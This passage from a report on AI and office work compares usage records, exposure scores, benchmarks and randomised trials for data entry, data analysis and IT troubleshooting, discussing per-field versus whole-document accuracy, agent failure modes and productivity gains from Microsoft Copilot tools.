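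Correcting software errors was the most common task in both samples in November 2025, making up 6% of chat conversations and a tenth of business records. This is a form of troubleshooting, but it is done mostly by programmers working directly with the code. Help-desk troubleshooting is rarer. Appel and colleagues found that diagnosing and resolving hardware and software problems rose from 1.6% of chat use in early 2025 to 2.5% that August. Over the same period, all debugging and error correction fell from 16.1% to 13.3%, while writing new code more than doubled to 8.6%. They suggest that models had become more reliable, so users had less to fix.

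Office and administrative tasks reached 13% of business traffic in November, up three percentage points in three months. Since most business use is automated, Anthropic takes this as a sign that companies are handing over routine back-office work, such as document processing and e-mail, to AI. Requests included building and maintaining invoice-processing systems (0.24% of traffic) and sorting e-mails into set categories (0.23%).

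The clearest evidence of AI use in data analysis comes from a later edition of the index, for which Anthropic classified conversations by what they produced. About 82% of conversations that produced a database query were for work, one of the highest shares for any type of output.

A task's share of AI traffic is a poor guide to how much of that task machines have taken over. The 6% is a share of Claude's conversations, and nobody knows what share of the world's software errors those conversations cover. One request can also replace a lot of work. A clerk who asks Claude to read each of a thousand invoices leaves a thousand records, while a programmer who asks for a script to read them may leave only one, classed as programming rather than data entry.

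### Observed exposure

To turn these records into a score for each job, Massenkoff and McCrory created a measure called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if it passes two tests. Eloundou and colleagues must have rated it as feasible for a language model, with or without other software, and Claude's records must show enough work-related use of it. The job's score is then

E = Σ sᵢ × cᵢ × wᵢ

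where sᵢ is the share of working time that task i takes, cᵢ is 1 if the task is covered and 0 if not, and wᵢ is 1 for automated use and 0.5 for augmentative use. Suppose a job has three tasks, which take 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. People have Claude do the first by itself, use it as a helper on the second and never use it for the third. The score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 65%.

Computer programmers have the highest score. CBS News published the ten most exposed occupations, and these six are the most relevant here:

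| Occupation | Main work | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | writing and correcting software | 75% |
| Customer service representatives | answering customers | 70% |
| Data entry keyers | data entry | 67% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | data analysis, marketing | 65% |
| Financial and investment analysts | data analysis | 57% |
| Computer user support specialists | troubleshooting | 47% |

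Support specialists rank tenth on the list. Network administrators, database administrators and data scientists are not on it, so each is at 47% or below. The order fits the jobs' task lists. Massenkoff and McCrory report significant automation of the keyer's main task, whereas support specialists divide their time among many tasks.

A task counts as covered in these percentages once it passes a minimum level of use, whether one keyer in a hundred uses Claude for it or nearly all of them do. A score of 67% therefore does not mean that Claude does two-thirds of the country's keying. The same score can also describe very different jobs. A job scores 50% if workers use Claude as a helper on everything they do, but also if Claude has taken over half the job and nobody uses it for the rest. An employer could perhaps manage with half the staff in the second case, while in the first every task still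 needs a person.

The half weight for augmentation and the minimum level of use are both judgement calls. Massenkoff and McCrory tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of occupations barely changed. This is stronger evidence for the order of the jobs in the table than for any single percentage.

Observed exposure for computing and mathematical jobs is 33%, compared with the 94% that Eloundou's ratings imply. Massenkoff and McCrory attribute such gaps to the limits of the models, legal restrictions, the need for special software and the time people spend on checking. They give the example of authorising a drug refill, which a model could speed up but which never appeared in the records of Claude use. The gap also exaggerates how much feasible work remains untouched by AI, because of how observed exposure is measured. A job in which people use Claude for every task, but always as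 a helper, could never score more than 50%, and work that people do with other companies' models does not count.

### Counting only what works

Neither score measures whether the machine did the task well. In its January report, Anthropic therefore calculated what it calls effective coverage, the share of a worker's day that Claude can complete successfully. It multiplies each task's share of working time by Claude's success rate on that task and adds up the results. If a task fills 60% of the day and Claude succeeds at it 80% of the time, the task contributes 48 percentage points.

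Data entry keyers rank higher on this measure, with effective coverage among the highest of any occupation. Claude's records include only two of their nine tasks, but one of these, reading and entering data from source documents, takes the most time and has a high success rate. Anthropic also says Claude can do large parts of a database architect's work. For some other occupations, effective coverage is much lower even though Claude's records include nearly every task, because Claude fails at important tasks or because people spend most of their time on the few that are missing.

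Claude also judged whether it had succeeded. Anthropic compared Claude's verdicts with a researcher's on a small set of conversations and considers them right in direction but not exact. The average success rate was 67% in chat and 49% in business traffic. The business records contain only a single request and reply, so nobody could correct a first attempt. In business traffic, success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. These figures are from models of November 2025, and newer ones can handle longer tasks. The success rates also depend on what people choose to try. Users who expect Claude to fail at diagnosing a network fault won't ask it to, which raises the success rate.

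### Asking the users

In a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026, about 9,700 Claude users estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Anthropic linked their answers to a sample of their sessions. People in occupations with higher observed exposure tended to report that AI could do more of their work. Respondents' estimates were usually above the observed score for their occupation and below the theoretical one. Nearly six in ten expected the share to be larger a year later.

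This suggests that the usage records understate what AI can do, at least for people who use it often. But the sample is far from typical, since Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions, and around 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees. People with at least 15 years in their line of work put the share about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year. Experienced workers may know better what their jobs involve, or they may do harder work. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and an understanding of the situation.

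### What the user wants and what the AI does

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. It classifies each conversation twice, once by the activities the user was trying to complete and once by the activities the AI performed. When someone asks for help with a faulty computer, for example, the user is trying to resolve a computer problem, while the AI is advising a person on the use of technology. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities had nothing in common.

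The distinction is especially useful for troubleshooting. In this example the AI does what a help-desk technician would do, and the user, who might be a nurse or an accountant, does the repair. From a log of only the user's goal, a researcher might infer that AI assists people who fix computers, and would need the AI's side of the conversation to see that it is doing part of the technician's job.

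Tomlinson and colleagues used these data to calculate an applicability score for each occupation. An activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. It adds its weight in the job, multiplied by its completion rate (the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the user's task) and its scope (the share in which Copilot showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity). An activity with a weight of 30%, a completion rate of 80% and a scope of 50% adds 0.12. Multiplying three fractions gives small numbers, so even the highest-scoring group, media and communication workers, scores only 0.38. The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing jobs.

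Mathematical occupations, including data scientists and statisticians, score 0.32. Computer occupations, including support specialists and network and database administrators, score 0.29. Data entry keyers, who rank first in the International Labour Organization's index, belong to a group that scores 0.25, but that group also includes general office clerks and others, so the keyers' own score may be quite different. The score for mathematical occupations is surprising, because data analysis was among the activities that Copilot did worst. Presumably these workers also spend a lot of time explaining and writing up their results, which Copilot did well.

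These findings describe a 2024 chatbot that could give advice but not carry it out. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that models have improved dramatically since then, and that agents are a particularly important advance. The poor results on data analysis therefore apply to 2024 models. The split between users' goals and the AI's actions will probably also look different for agents, since an agent that fixes a computer itself does the task the user wanted done.

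### What usage records cannot show

Each set of usage records covers only one company's customers. Tomlinson and colleagues note that people use Claude more for programming and mathematics and ChatGPT more for writing. Ranking occupations by Claude's records will therefore tend to place programmers higher, and ranking them by ChatGPT's would probably do the same for people who write for a living. BLS reduces this bias somewhat by using data from both Anthropic and Microsoft.

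The records also don't show whether anyone lost work, or who did. A conversation about entering invoices may come from a keyer, a bookkeeper or a small shop owner who employs neither. BLS states that neither usage source directly measures whether workers in a given occupation used AI. The nurse who asks a chatbot about a frozen laptop might otherwise have filed a help desk ticket, or might just have restarted the machine. Anthropic believes that AI probably does replace manual work in data entry, but it did not measure this. Massenkoff and McCrory had to use employment surveys to look for effects on workers, and they found no clear rise in unemployment in the most exposed jobs.

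The labels are also uncertain. Tomlinson and colleagues compared two people's classifications of the same conversations and found that agreement averaged about 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between a person and the model was about 0.40. Many conversations could reasonably fit several work activities.

A job's score also depends on how long each task takes, which US occupational data do not record. If the first two tasks in the 65% example took 30% and 50% of the time instead of 50% and 30%, the score would drop to 55%. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) took the frequency of each task from surveys of workers and asked a language model which of two tasks takes longer to do once. From this they calculated durations that add up to a seven-hour day.

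With these time weights, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations on an Eloundou-style ranking dropped out of the top 25. Nine of the 11 were clerical or customer service jobs, including bookkeeping clerks and insurance claims clerks. Their replacements included statisticians, actuaries and computer programmers. Updating a record is quick, so a clerk may have many exposed tasks that together fill little of the day, while an analyst may spend most of the day on one or two. For actuaries, exposed work made up 37% of tasks but 89% of working time. Data analysis is therefore more exposed by this measure than by a simple count of tasks.

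Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also had to rely on a model to estimate how much time tasks take. They compared its rankings with those of 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, which did not include data entry or technical support, and found statistically significant agreement in four. Anthropic's effective coverage measure uses time shares from the company's earlier work, which a language model estimated directly. The two sets of time shares are only moderately similar, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The difference probably matters less for keyers than for most workers, because one task dominates their day on any plausible estimate.

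One way to test an exposure score is to compare it with data its makers did not use. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that official job projections are slightly lower for occupations with higher observed exposure. However, the comparison is not fully independent, because BLS used exposure scores, including Eloundou's, to decide which occupations to examine for AI effects in its projections. This overlap may not explain much of the relationship, since the projections show no such relationship with Eloundou's scores alone. A survey of actual use is a better test. Bick and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of Americans about their use of AI at work. According to the investment firm Apollo (2026), existing exposure measures explained only about half of the variation in adoption. Much of the rest came from differences between individuals, so two keyers with identical tasks may use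 AI very differently.

### Programming and the belief that routine work goes first

Programmers have the highest observed exposure, even though writing a program is nonroutine in the sense of Autor, Levy and Murnane, because nobody can write down rules that cover every case. If machines took over routine work first, data entry should be far ahead of programming. Computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of Claude's chat use and nearly half of its business traffic in November 2025. The tasks people bring to Claude also require more education than average, 14.4 years compared with 13.2 by Anthropic's estimate.

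Some of this lead reflects where the records come from. Programmers already work in text on a computer, they were among the first to adopt these tools, and Claude is especially popular with them. Older technology had also taken over much of the routine work before Claude existed, and Anthropic's logs don't include work done by character-recognition programs or RPA scripts. TechInformed reports that BLS attributes the decline in data entry work to AI, machine learning, mobile data capture and character recognition.

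But the artefacts are unlikely to explain everything, because programming also meets most of Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's conditions for machine learning. Its inputs and outputs are digital, examples are abundant, and a programmer can often find out within seconds whether the code runs and passes its tests. This keeps the cost of checking (v in the cost condition for automation) low. Data entry has the same advantages. The two occupations differ greatly in pay and training, yet their scores are only eight percentage points apart. For language models, how easily someone can supply the material and check the result seems to be a better guide than how routine the task is.

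This would also explain why troubleshooting appears at both the high and low ends of the evidence. A software error usually comes with the code, an error message and a way to test the fix, while a support technician may have only a user's vague description and a device elsewhere in the building. The 57% score for financial analysts is harder to explain, because a wrong figure in an analysis can look normal. They may use Claude mainly to draft and summarise, but a single score for the whole occupation cannot show this.

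## Tests of AI systems on the three kinds of task

Usage records show what people ask AI to do, but they are a poor guide to how well it performs, because users choose the tasks and Anthropic relied on Claude to judge Claude's success. A benchmark avoids both problems by giving every model the same set of tasks with known answers. In the tests below, the AI works without human help or correction.

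### How accurately models enter data

Researchers test data entry by giving a model documents and a list of fields, then comparing the values it extracts with an answer key. *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* (Balasubramanian, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test on breast cancer reports from a large British health study. A trained annotator had already extracted 51 features, such as tumour size, from each report. The researchers refined their instructions to the models on 28 reports, then compared five models with the annotator on another 83. The annotator got 95.4% of the values right. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, got 96.1%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which a hospital can run on its own computers, got 94.7%. Neither model's accuracy differed significantly from the annotator's.

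The researchers accepted a value in the answer key as correct, without checking it, whenever GPT-4o and the annotator agreed on it. A physician ruled only on the disagreements, with help from another copy of GPT-4o. Any mistake that GPT-4o and the annotator shared therefore counted as the right answer, and a Llama model that avoided it was marked wrong. Shared mistakes raise the scores of GPT-4o and the annotator equally, but the copy of GPT-4o that helped the physician may have biased the rulings towards GPT-4o.

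In a smaller experiment, the person was clearly more accurate than the models. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared a research assistant with three models on 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, each with 185 fields to fill in. The assistant got 98.4% of the fields right and the best model got 86.0%, which is about three errors per report for the assistant and 26 for the model. The researchers wanted to keep patient data off outside servers, so they tested only models small enough to run on a single personal computer. The leading models are much larger and would probably have done better.

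The experiment is more useful for showing where people and models go wrong. The best model was right on 97% of dates, 93% of numbers, 80% of free-text fields and 77% of fields that required a choice from a fixed list. Most of the 185 fields were of the last kind, so these figures cannot average 86%, and their order is more reliable than the percentages themselves. The model had trouble with negation and with matching a doctor's wording to the approved term. The human assistant rarely misunderstood the medicine but sometimes broke the rules for entering it, for instance by putting a nodule's three dimensions together when the database had a separate field for each.

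Simple software can catch a missing dimension or an impossible date, but not a wrong diagnosis chosen from a list of valid ones. Li and colleagues therefore recommend automatic checks for dates and numbers, and human review for fields that need interpretation. An office that followed this advice would need fewer people, but they would have to understand the documents better than a keyer does.

Invoices are easier. In an experiment on 2,400 computer-generated electricity bills, Gómez and Sánchez got the best results when they included three example bills in the model's instructions. With those examples, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, reached an F1 score of 97.6%. (F1 combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of the document's values that the model found.) Without examples, the score was more than 19 percentage points lower. The example bills had different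 layouts from the test bills, so the model could handle unfamiliar layouts, which had cut the older classifier's accuracy to 67%. However, the researchers scored only the fields that remained after the PDFs were converted to text. The conversion tool missed some values in margins and images, and an office would still have to enter those.

### Why 99% accuracy is not enough

Data entry is further from solved than accuracy per field suggests, because small error rates add up over a whole document, as in the earlier example of a ten-field invoice. With 20 fields at 99% accuracy each and independent errors, the chance that the whole document is correct is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Nobody knows which documents are in the remaining 18%, nearly one in five, that contain an error.

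By the same arithmetic, the human annotator of the pathology reports, who got 95.4% of features right, would get all 51 right in only about 9% of reports. GPT-4o would do so in about 13%.

Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, measured both kinds of accuracy. The table shows their results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on three kinds of document. The last column shows the result of the same calculation, the accuracy per field raised to the power of the number of fields.

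| Material | Fields | Fields right | Whole documents right | Prediction if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news and filings | 7 | 94.9% | 70% | 69% |
| Texts containing personal data | 56 | 97.9% | 46% | 30% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 30% | 35% |

Accuracy per field is highest for the texts with personal data, yet more than half of them come out with at least one error. The prediction is roughly right for the short records and too pessimistic for the long one, presumably because errors cluster in difficult documents. This clustering helps employers, because the same number of errors then affects fewer documents. The insurance claims have only four fields, but each holds several smaller items, such as the policy number and the holder's name, which probably explains the low score. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the comparison, did about as well as GPT-5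 on the texts with personal data and scored the same 30% on the insurance claims.

Many of the models' mistakes were ones a tired clerk could make, such as picking the wrong date when a document contained several, overlooking information, or copying slightly too much or too little text. Goh and Mueller found major errors in the answer keys of every existing dataset they examined, so they had to correct the keys or write their own. A gap of a point or two between models on older tests may therefore reflect mistakes in the key.

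Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, a company whose software flags extractions that are likely to be wrong. The company has an interest in showing that such errors are common, though it has published the test data so that others can check. Goh and Mueller found that asking a model to grade the extracted data worked only moderately well. Their own method, which combines five differently worded checks, did better. They describe clients who review 1–5% of cases by hand and automate the rest. Those clients must have easier documents than the ones in the table or tolerate some errors, because GPT-5 made at least one error in 30% to 70% of the documents tested.

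Newer models still fail often on long documents when every detail has to be right. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for GDP.pdf, a benchmark in which models answer professional questions from 100 PDF files totaling 4,592 pages. The evidence may be spread across text, tables, charts and footnotes. A model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion that experts wrote for it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 33.2%. These tasks are harder than keying an invoice, so the result is weak evidence of how well models handle ordinary forms.

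### The cost per document, and who does the checking

*Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on one kind of checking, which is work that people are expected to keep when machines take over data entry. The models reviewed lawyers' invoices against a client's billing rules. A reviewer looks for charges such as clerical work billed at a lawyer's rate, then approves or disputes the invoice. Nine experienced reviewers agreed on the right answers for 50 invoices, some real and some invented. The best model made the right decision on 92% of invoices, compared with 72% for experienced lawyers. The gap was wider on individual charges, with F1 scores of 81% for the best models and 43% for the best group of people.

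The human reviewers took an average of 194 to 316 seconds per invoice, depending on the group, at an average cost of $4.27. The fastest model took 3.6 seconds. Whitehouse and colleagues estimated a saving of 99.97%, which would reduce the cost to about a tenth of a cent per invoice. Whitehouse and colleagues all work for Onit, which sells software to legal departments. Lawyers also cost far more than data entry clerks. The agent that Schulz and colleagues built cost 19 cents per report because it had to click through a web portal to find each one. That is still little compared with the cost of a clerk's time, so the main cost is checking.

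The reviewers in the experiment applied written rules to text that was already correct, so the result does not show that a model can do all the checking. Comparing an extracted amount with a blurred scan is a different job, and a model that misread the scan once may misread it again.

### Queries that run and answers that are right

As the password-reset example showed, a query can return a misleading answer without an error message, and such mistakes are hard to test for. Suppose a help-desk manager asks for the average time it takes to close a ticket. Staff closed 90 of last week's tickets in an average of two hours, and the other ten are still open after three days. The open tickets have no closing time, and SQL's averaging function skips empty values, so the query returns two hours and leaves out the ten slowest tickets.

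This query would pass a benchmark that only checked whether queries ran. Well-known tests of database queries, such as BIRD and Spider 2.0, therefore compare the result of the model's query with a reference result. This comparison catches the mistake only if whoever wrote the reference considered the open tickets.

Models can also get simple questions about a table wrong. In another of Goh and Mueller's tests, a model had to report seven facts about a table, including the number of rows and the smallest and largest values. GPT-5 got all seven right for 76% of tables. Agents that can write and run code have an advantage on such questions, since a program counts rows without mistakes.

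Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes a harder test, which gives agents such tools. It has 80 questions of the sort business and data analysts answer, based on real spreadsheets and documents from 14 fields. Some questions require the agent to use California's reports on its spending in 1997–2001 and 2024 on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Some only require looking up and adding figures, while others involve building a model of a company's cash flow. The firm keeps the questions private so that models cannot have learned the answers in training.

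Each model attempts every question five times, and the main score is the share it gets right all five times. When the test appeared in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with 54%. By early December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 62.5%, or 50 of the 80 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 81% of the questions at least once in five attempts, but only 41% every time. It was inconsistent on the 40% in between, so whether a manager got the right figure depended on luck. Testing each question only once would not have shown this. A company could run the agent several times and send a question to an analyst whenever the answers differ.

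Repeating a question does not help if the agent makes the same mistake each time, and GPT-6.2 Astra may be closer to that pattern. No model on the December leaderboard averaged more than 71.3% on single attempts, so Astra failed at least 28.7% of its attempts. All these failures were on the 30 questions that it did not get right every time, so it must have been wrong in at least three-quarters of its attempts at those questions. A more consistent agent is easier to trust on the questions it can answer, but its errors are harder to notice.

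Artificial Analysis also classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models. In 57% of them, the model chose a wrong source or interpretation early and kept using it. Many attempts failed in more than one way. Grok 4.5 often replaced information in the documents with its own assumptions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview more often made mistakes in modelling, scaling or adding up. Most of the failures therefore began before the calculation, so a reviewer who checks only the formulas will miss them, and a reviewer who goes back to the sources has to repeat much of the analyst's work.

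The best models in August cost between one and two dollars per question, much less than an hour of an analyst's time. Two other models both scored 20%, although one cost $1.34 per question and the other five cents. The firm's announcement does not include a score for human analysts. Some questions require judgement about which exceptions apply, and a person working alone might not get the expected figure five times out of five either.

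### Finding the cause of an incident

The best-known tests of troubleshooting come from *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which IBM researchers developed with academics. *ITBench* has 102 scenarios covering service reliability, security and compliance, and the management of computing costs. Agents based on the leading models of the time resolved 11.4% of the reliability scenarios, 25.2% of the security and compliance scenarios, and 25.8% of the cost scenarios. The cost figure excludes scenarios about detecting unusual spending, on which the agents had an F1 score of 0.35.

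Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) introduced a new version of the reliability test in May 2026. It covers 59 incidents in systems that run on Kubernetes, software that spreads a company's programs across many servers and keeps them running. The agent gets a folder of saved alerts, logs, traces and measurements instead of a live system, together with a map of which programs depend on which. It can search these files with typed commands for up to 100 turns and must then list the components that caused the incident.

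In one of the incidents, users could not load a website. An agent read the alerts to find out when the trouble began. From the traces and logs, it found that the failures were in traffic to the front end, the part of the site that users see, and it used the map to identify the programs involved. It then read the configuration files and found a network policy, a rule about which programs may exchange data, that blocked every port on the front end. The agent correctly named that policy as the root cause.

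The scoring is strict about missed causes and gives partial credit for extra ones. If the agent misses any true cause, it scores zero. Otherwise, the score is

true causes listed / all components listed

An agent that lists only the network policy scores 1. If it also lists the front end and a database, it scores one third. If the incident has two causes and the agent finds one, it scores zero. Each model tries every incident three times, and its result is the average score.

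Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result in May, 47%, at a cost of $5.38 per incident. A model could get about the same score by always finding the cause but also listing one component that was not at fault, so the result does not mean that Opus diagnosed 47% of the incidents. Gemma 4 31B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 37% at 14 cents per incident.

Longer investigations did not produce better answers. GPT-5.5 took 31 turns on average and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns and scored 30%. Models that investigated longer tended to list symptoms as causes. Some also listed the tool that the testers had used to create the fault. This is an error under the answer key, although the tool did in a sense cause the incident. A real outage would rarely involve such a tool.

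The 11.4% from 2025 and the 47% from 2026 count different things, so the rise doesn't measure progress. The first is the share of scenarios that agents resolved. The second is an average score on ITBench-AA, which gives agents full or partial credit for naming causes from saved files and involves no repair.

Scores on ITBench-AA itself are easier to compare over time. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, needed the fewest turns of any model but was not among the top three. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest general models that month, were not in the top three either, but Artificial Analysis may not have tested them yet.

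### How agents fail

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 310 attempts at ITBench's reliability incidents and sorted the failures into 14 types. They compared three models: Google's Gemini 3 Flash and two that anyone can download, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B.

Poor verification was the strongest predictor of failure. An agent would find a promising signal, accept it as the answer and stop without testing it. Gemini 3 Flash's failed attempts showed this fault much more often than its successful ones. The article is not quite consistent, though, since it also lists poor verification among the faults that agents can recover from. Repeating a step was mostly harmless. More than 90% of Kimi K2's successful attempts included repetition, and an engineer may also have good reason to look at the same measurement twice.

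The weaker models' failed attempts went wrong in more ways. Failed attempts by GPT-OSS-120B contained 5.3 types of failure on average, compared with 2.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B also lost track of earlier parts of the investigation in about a quarter of its attempts. Kimi K2 often identified the right next step but then did something else. In about a quarter of its failures, it strayed from the task, for instance by abandoning the incident to debug its own search scripts.

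Sebin and colleagues recommend that software outside the model decide when an agent has finished. The agent would have to show that the alert has cleared or that a measurement has returned to normal. Checking would then take less work, because nobody would have to read the agent's reasoning. However, this approach requires a live system in which the agent can try a repair, which carries risks.

The study used a more lenient score than ITBench-AA. It measured recall, the share of true causes that appear anywhere on the agent's list, and agents could list up to about five possible causes. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.5%. High recall is enough for augmentation, because an engineer can check five possible causes in a few minutes. The stricter score is more relevant to an agent that carries out repairs by itself, since it has to identify which of the five is the true cause.

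### Help-desk work

The best models solve 99.1% of the cases in τ²-Bench Telecom, the main benchmark for help-desk conversations, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*. Some of the top scores belong to small, cheap models, and the test can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. In each case, an agent helps a simulated customer fix a phone or data connection. The agent can look up and change some things itself, but only the customer can change others, such as a setting on the phone. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* describes this as a test of coordination and communication as well as troubleshooting.

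Models do much worse when they must change records under company rules. EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark from ServiceNow, has 1,117 tasks in simulated business systems, including one for IT tickets. In a typical task, the agent must prepare for an audit by creating a folder with exactly four documents, sharing it with two auditors until a certain date, and marking two incidents as resolved but not closed. A program then inspects the databases and looks for broken policies and unintended side effects. If any check fails, the whole task fails.

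Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks but completed only 51% of the tasks. This is the same problem as with fields and documents. Success rates were 58% for e-mail tasks and 28% for IT service management, which includes tickets. Claude Fable 5 still ranked first on a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with 51.1%.

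The gap between 99% and 28% fits the way theory divides help-desk work. Current models reliably talk users through known procedures, at least in tests with simulated users, who may be more patient and precise than real ones. Wrongly closing a ticket is a small mistake that the user might never notice, but it can spoil an audit. A company that puts an agent on its help desk can expect it to handle conversations well long before it keeps accurate records.

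### How fast the scores are rising

The nonprofit METR has the longest series of results on a single scale. It measures a model's ability as a time horizon, a method foxphilip describes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Researchers first time skilled people on tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Researchers can also use 80%, which gives a shorter horizon.

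In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because most of its original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*.

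Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis of METR's data from earlier in 2026, found the same rate, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as this training took up a large part of companies' computing budgets. METR's November figure does not yet show a slowdown.

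This trend applies most directly to software faults, where a model can run the program to see whether a fix works. It may not carry over to other office work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people treat a measure of software tasks as a forecast for knowledge work in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on several measures, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Much of data analysis is hard to verify. The best score on the analyst test rose from 54% to 62.5% in four months, and the best score on ITBench-AA rose from 47% to 56.2% in six. These gains are quick, but they can't be converted into hours for comparison with METR's.

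Time horizons are also of little use for data entry. Keying an invoice takes a person about three minutes, which has long been within the models' horizon. People stay involved because models occasionally get a digit wrong, and a success rate of 50%, or even 80%, would be useless in an accounts office.

### What a test leaves out

The scores do not show which of the three kinds of work AI does best. Benchmark designers look for tasks that current models often fail, because a test that every model passes is no longer informative. Models would score near 100% on clean invoices with four fields each, or on password resets. The announcements of the analyst test and ITBench-AA also give no human score for comparison. An engineer given only a folder of files from an unfamiliar system might score no higher than 56%.

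In some ways, the tests are harder than the same work in a company. ITBench-AA gives every model the same general-purpose tools, whereas a company can add its own repair guides and records of past incidents. Because the models work from a snapshot, they also can't undo a recent change to see whether the problem stops.

In other ways, the tests are easier than the real work. The agent in ITBench-AA can read every file in the snapshot, but in a company, the crucial log may belong to a supplier, or to a team that does not let software agents read it. The snapshot also includes an accurate map of the system. Many companies have no such map or have an outdated one, and the only person who knows why a certain program runs at midnight may have left. For the data entry test, the researchers defined every field beforehand, whereas a new clerk in an office learns which of two dates counts as the invoice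 date by asking a colleague.

None of these benchmarks weights mistakes by the harm they would cause. EnterpriseOps-Gym comes closest, because it checks for damage elsewhere in the databases, but it counts a misfiled document and a deleted customer record each as one failed task. On ITBench-AA, every wrong diagnosis scores zero, whether it would waste five minutes of an engineer's time or lead an agent to restart a healthy database during working hours.

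## Experiments in which workers use AI

Benchmarks measure what AI can do by itself, but in most offices a person still works with it and decides which of its suggestions to accept. The best way to measure how much AI helps these workers is a randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random who gets the tool. If enough people take part, the two groups will be about equally skilled, so a difference in their results can be attributed to the tool. Simply comparing users with non-users can't isolate the tool's effect, because more capable workers may also be keener to try AI.

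### Two trials with IT administrators

The trials closest to everyday IT work come from Microsoft, which sells the tools it tested. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) describes the first, in which 181 hired freelancers worked in the control panels that companies use to manage accounts and devices, with invented data for a small organisation. Half also got Security Copilot, a chatbot that can search and summarise those data. Participants had to work out why users could not sign in, how a security policy would affect the people it covered, and which device settings broke company rules.

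Those with Copilot scored 34.5% higher and took 29.8% less time at equal accuracy. The gains depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question | Points available | Score without Copilot | Score with Copilot | Time with Copilot, at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one answer | 4 | 1.80 | 2.01 | 25% longer |
| Choose all that apply | 4 | 2.71 | 3.30 | 24% shorter |
| Open-ended | 3 | 0.67 | 1.66 | 61% shorter |
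| All questions | 11 | 5.18 | 6.97 | 30% shorter |

The open-ended questions required participants to collect facts from several places, for example by listing which policies had blocked which users on a given day. Language models do this sort of searching and summarising well. On the questions with one right answer, the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Copilot users took longer on these, partly because Copilot was slow to respond and partly because they seem to have spent the first question learning to use it. Participants with Copilot earned only 63% of all the points.

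The freelancers had full read-only access to the system, so the trial tested diagnosis but not repair. About half had a year or less of experience managing devices. A quarter of the group without Copilot said they had used another AI tool, usually ChatGPT. The trial therefore measures what Copilot adds to the tools people already had, and probably understates the difference between using AI and using none.

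A year later, Microsoft tested an AI agent that reviews access policies, which are rules such as "staff may open the payroll program only from a company laptop". Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, gave four tasks to 162 administrators who manage accounts and access rights, most with more than three years' experience. The administrators had to find two overlapping policies to merge, identify standard security policies the organisation lacked, plan how to introduce a new policy gradually, and apply the right policies to new users. Those with the agent's suggestions were 48% more accurate than those without them and, at equal accuracy, 43% faster.

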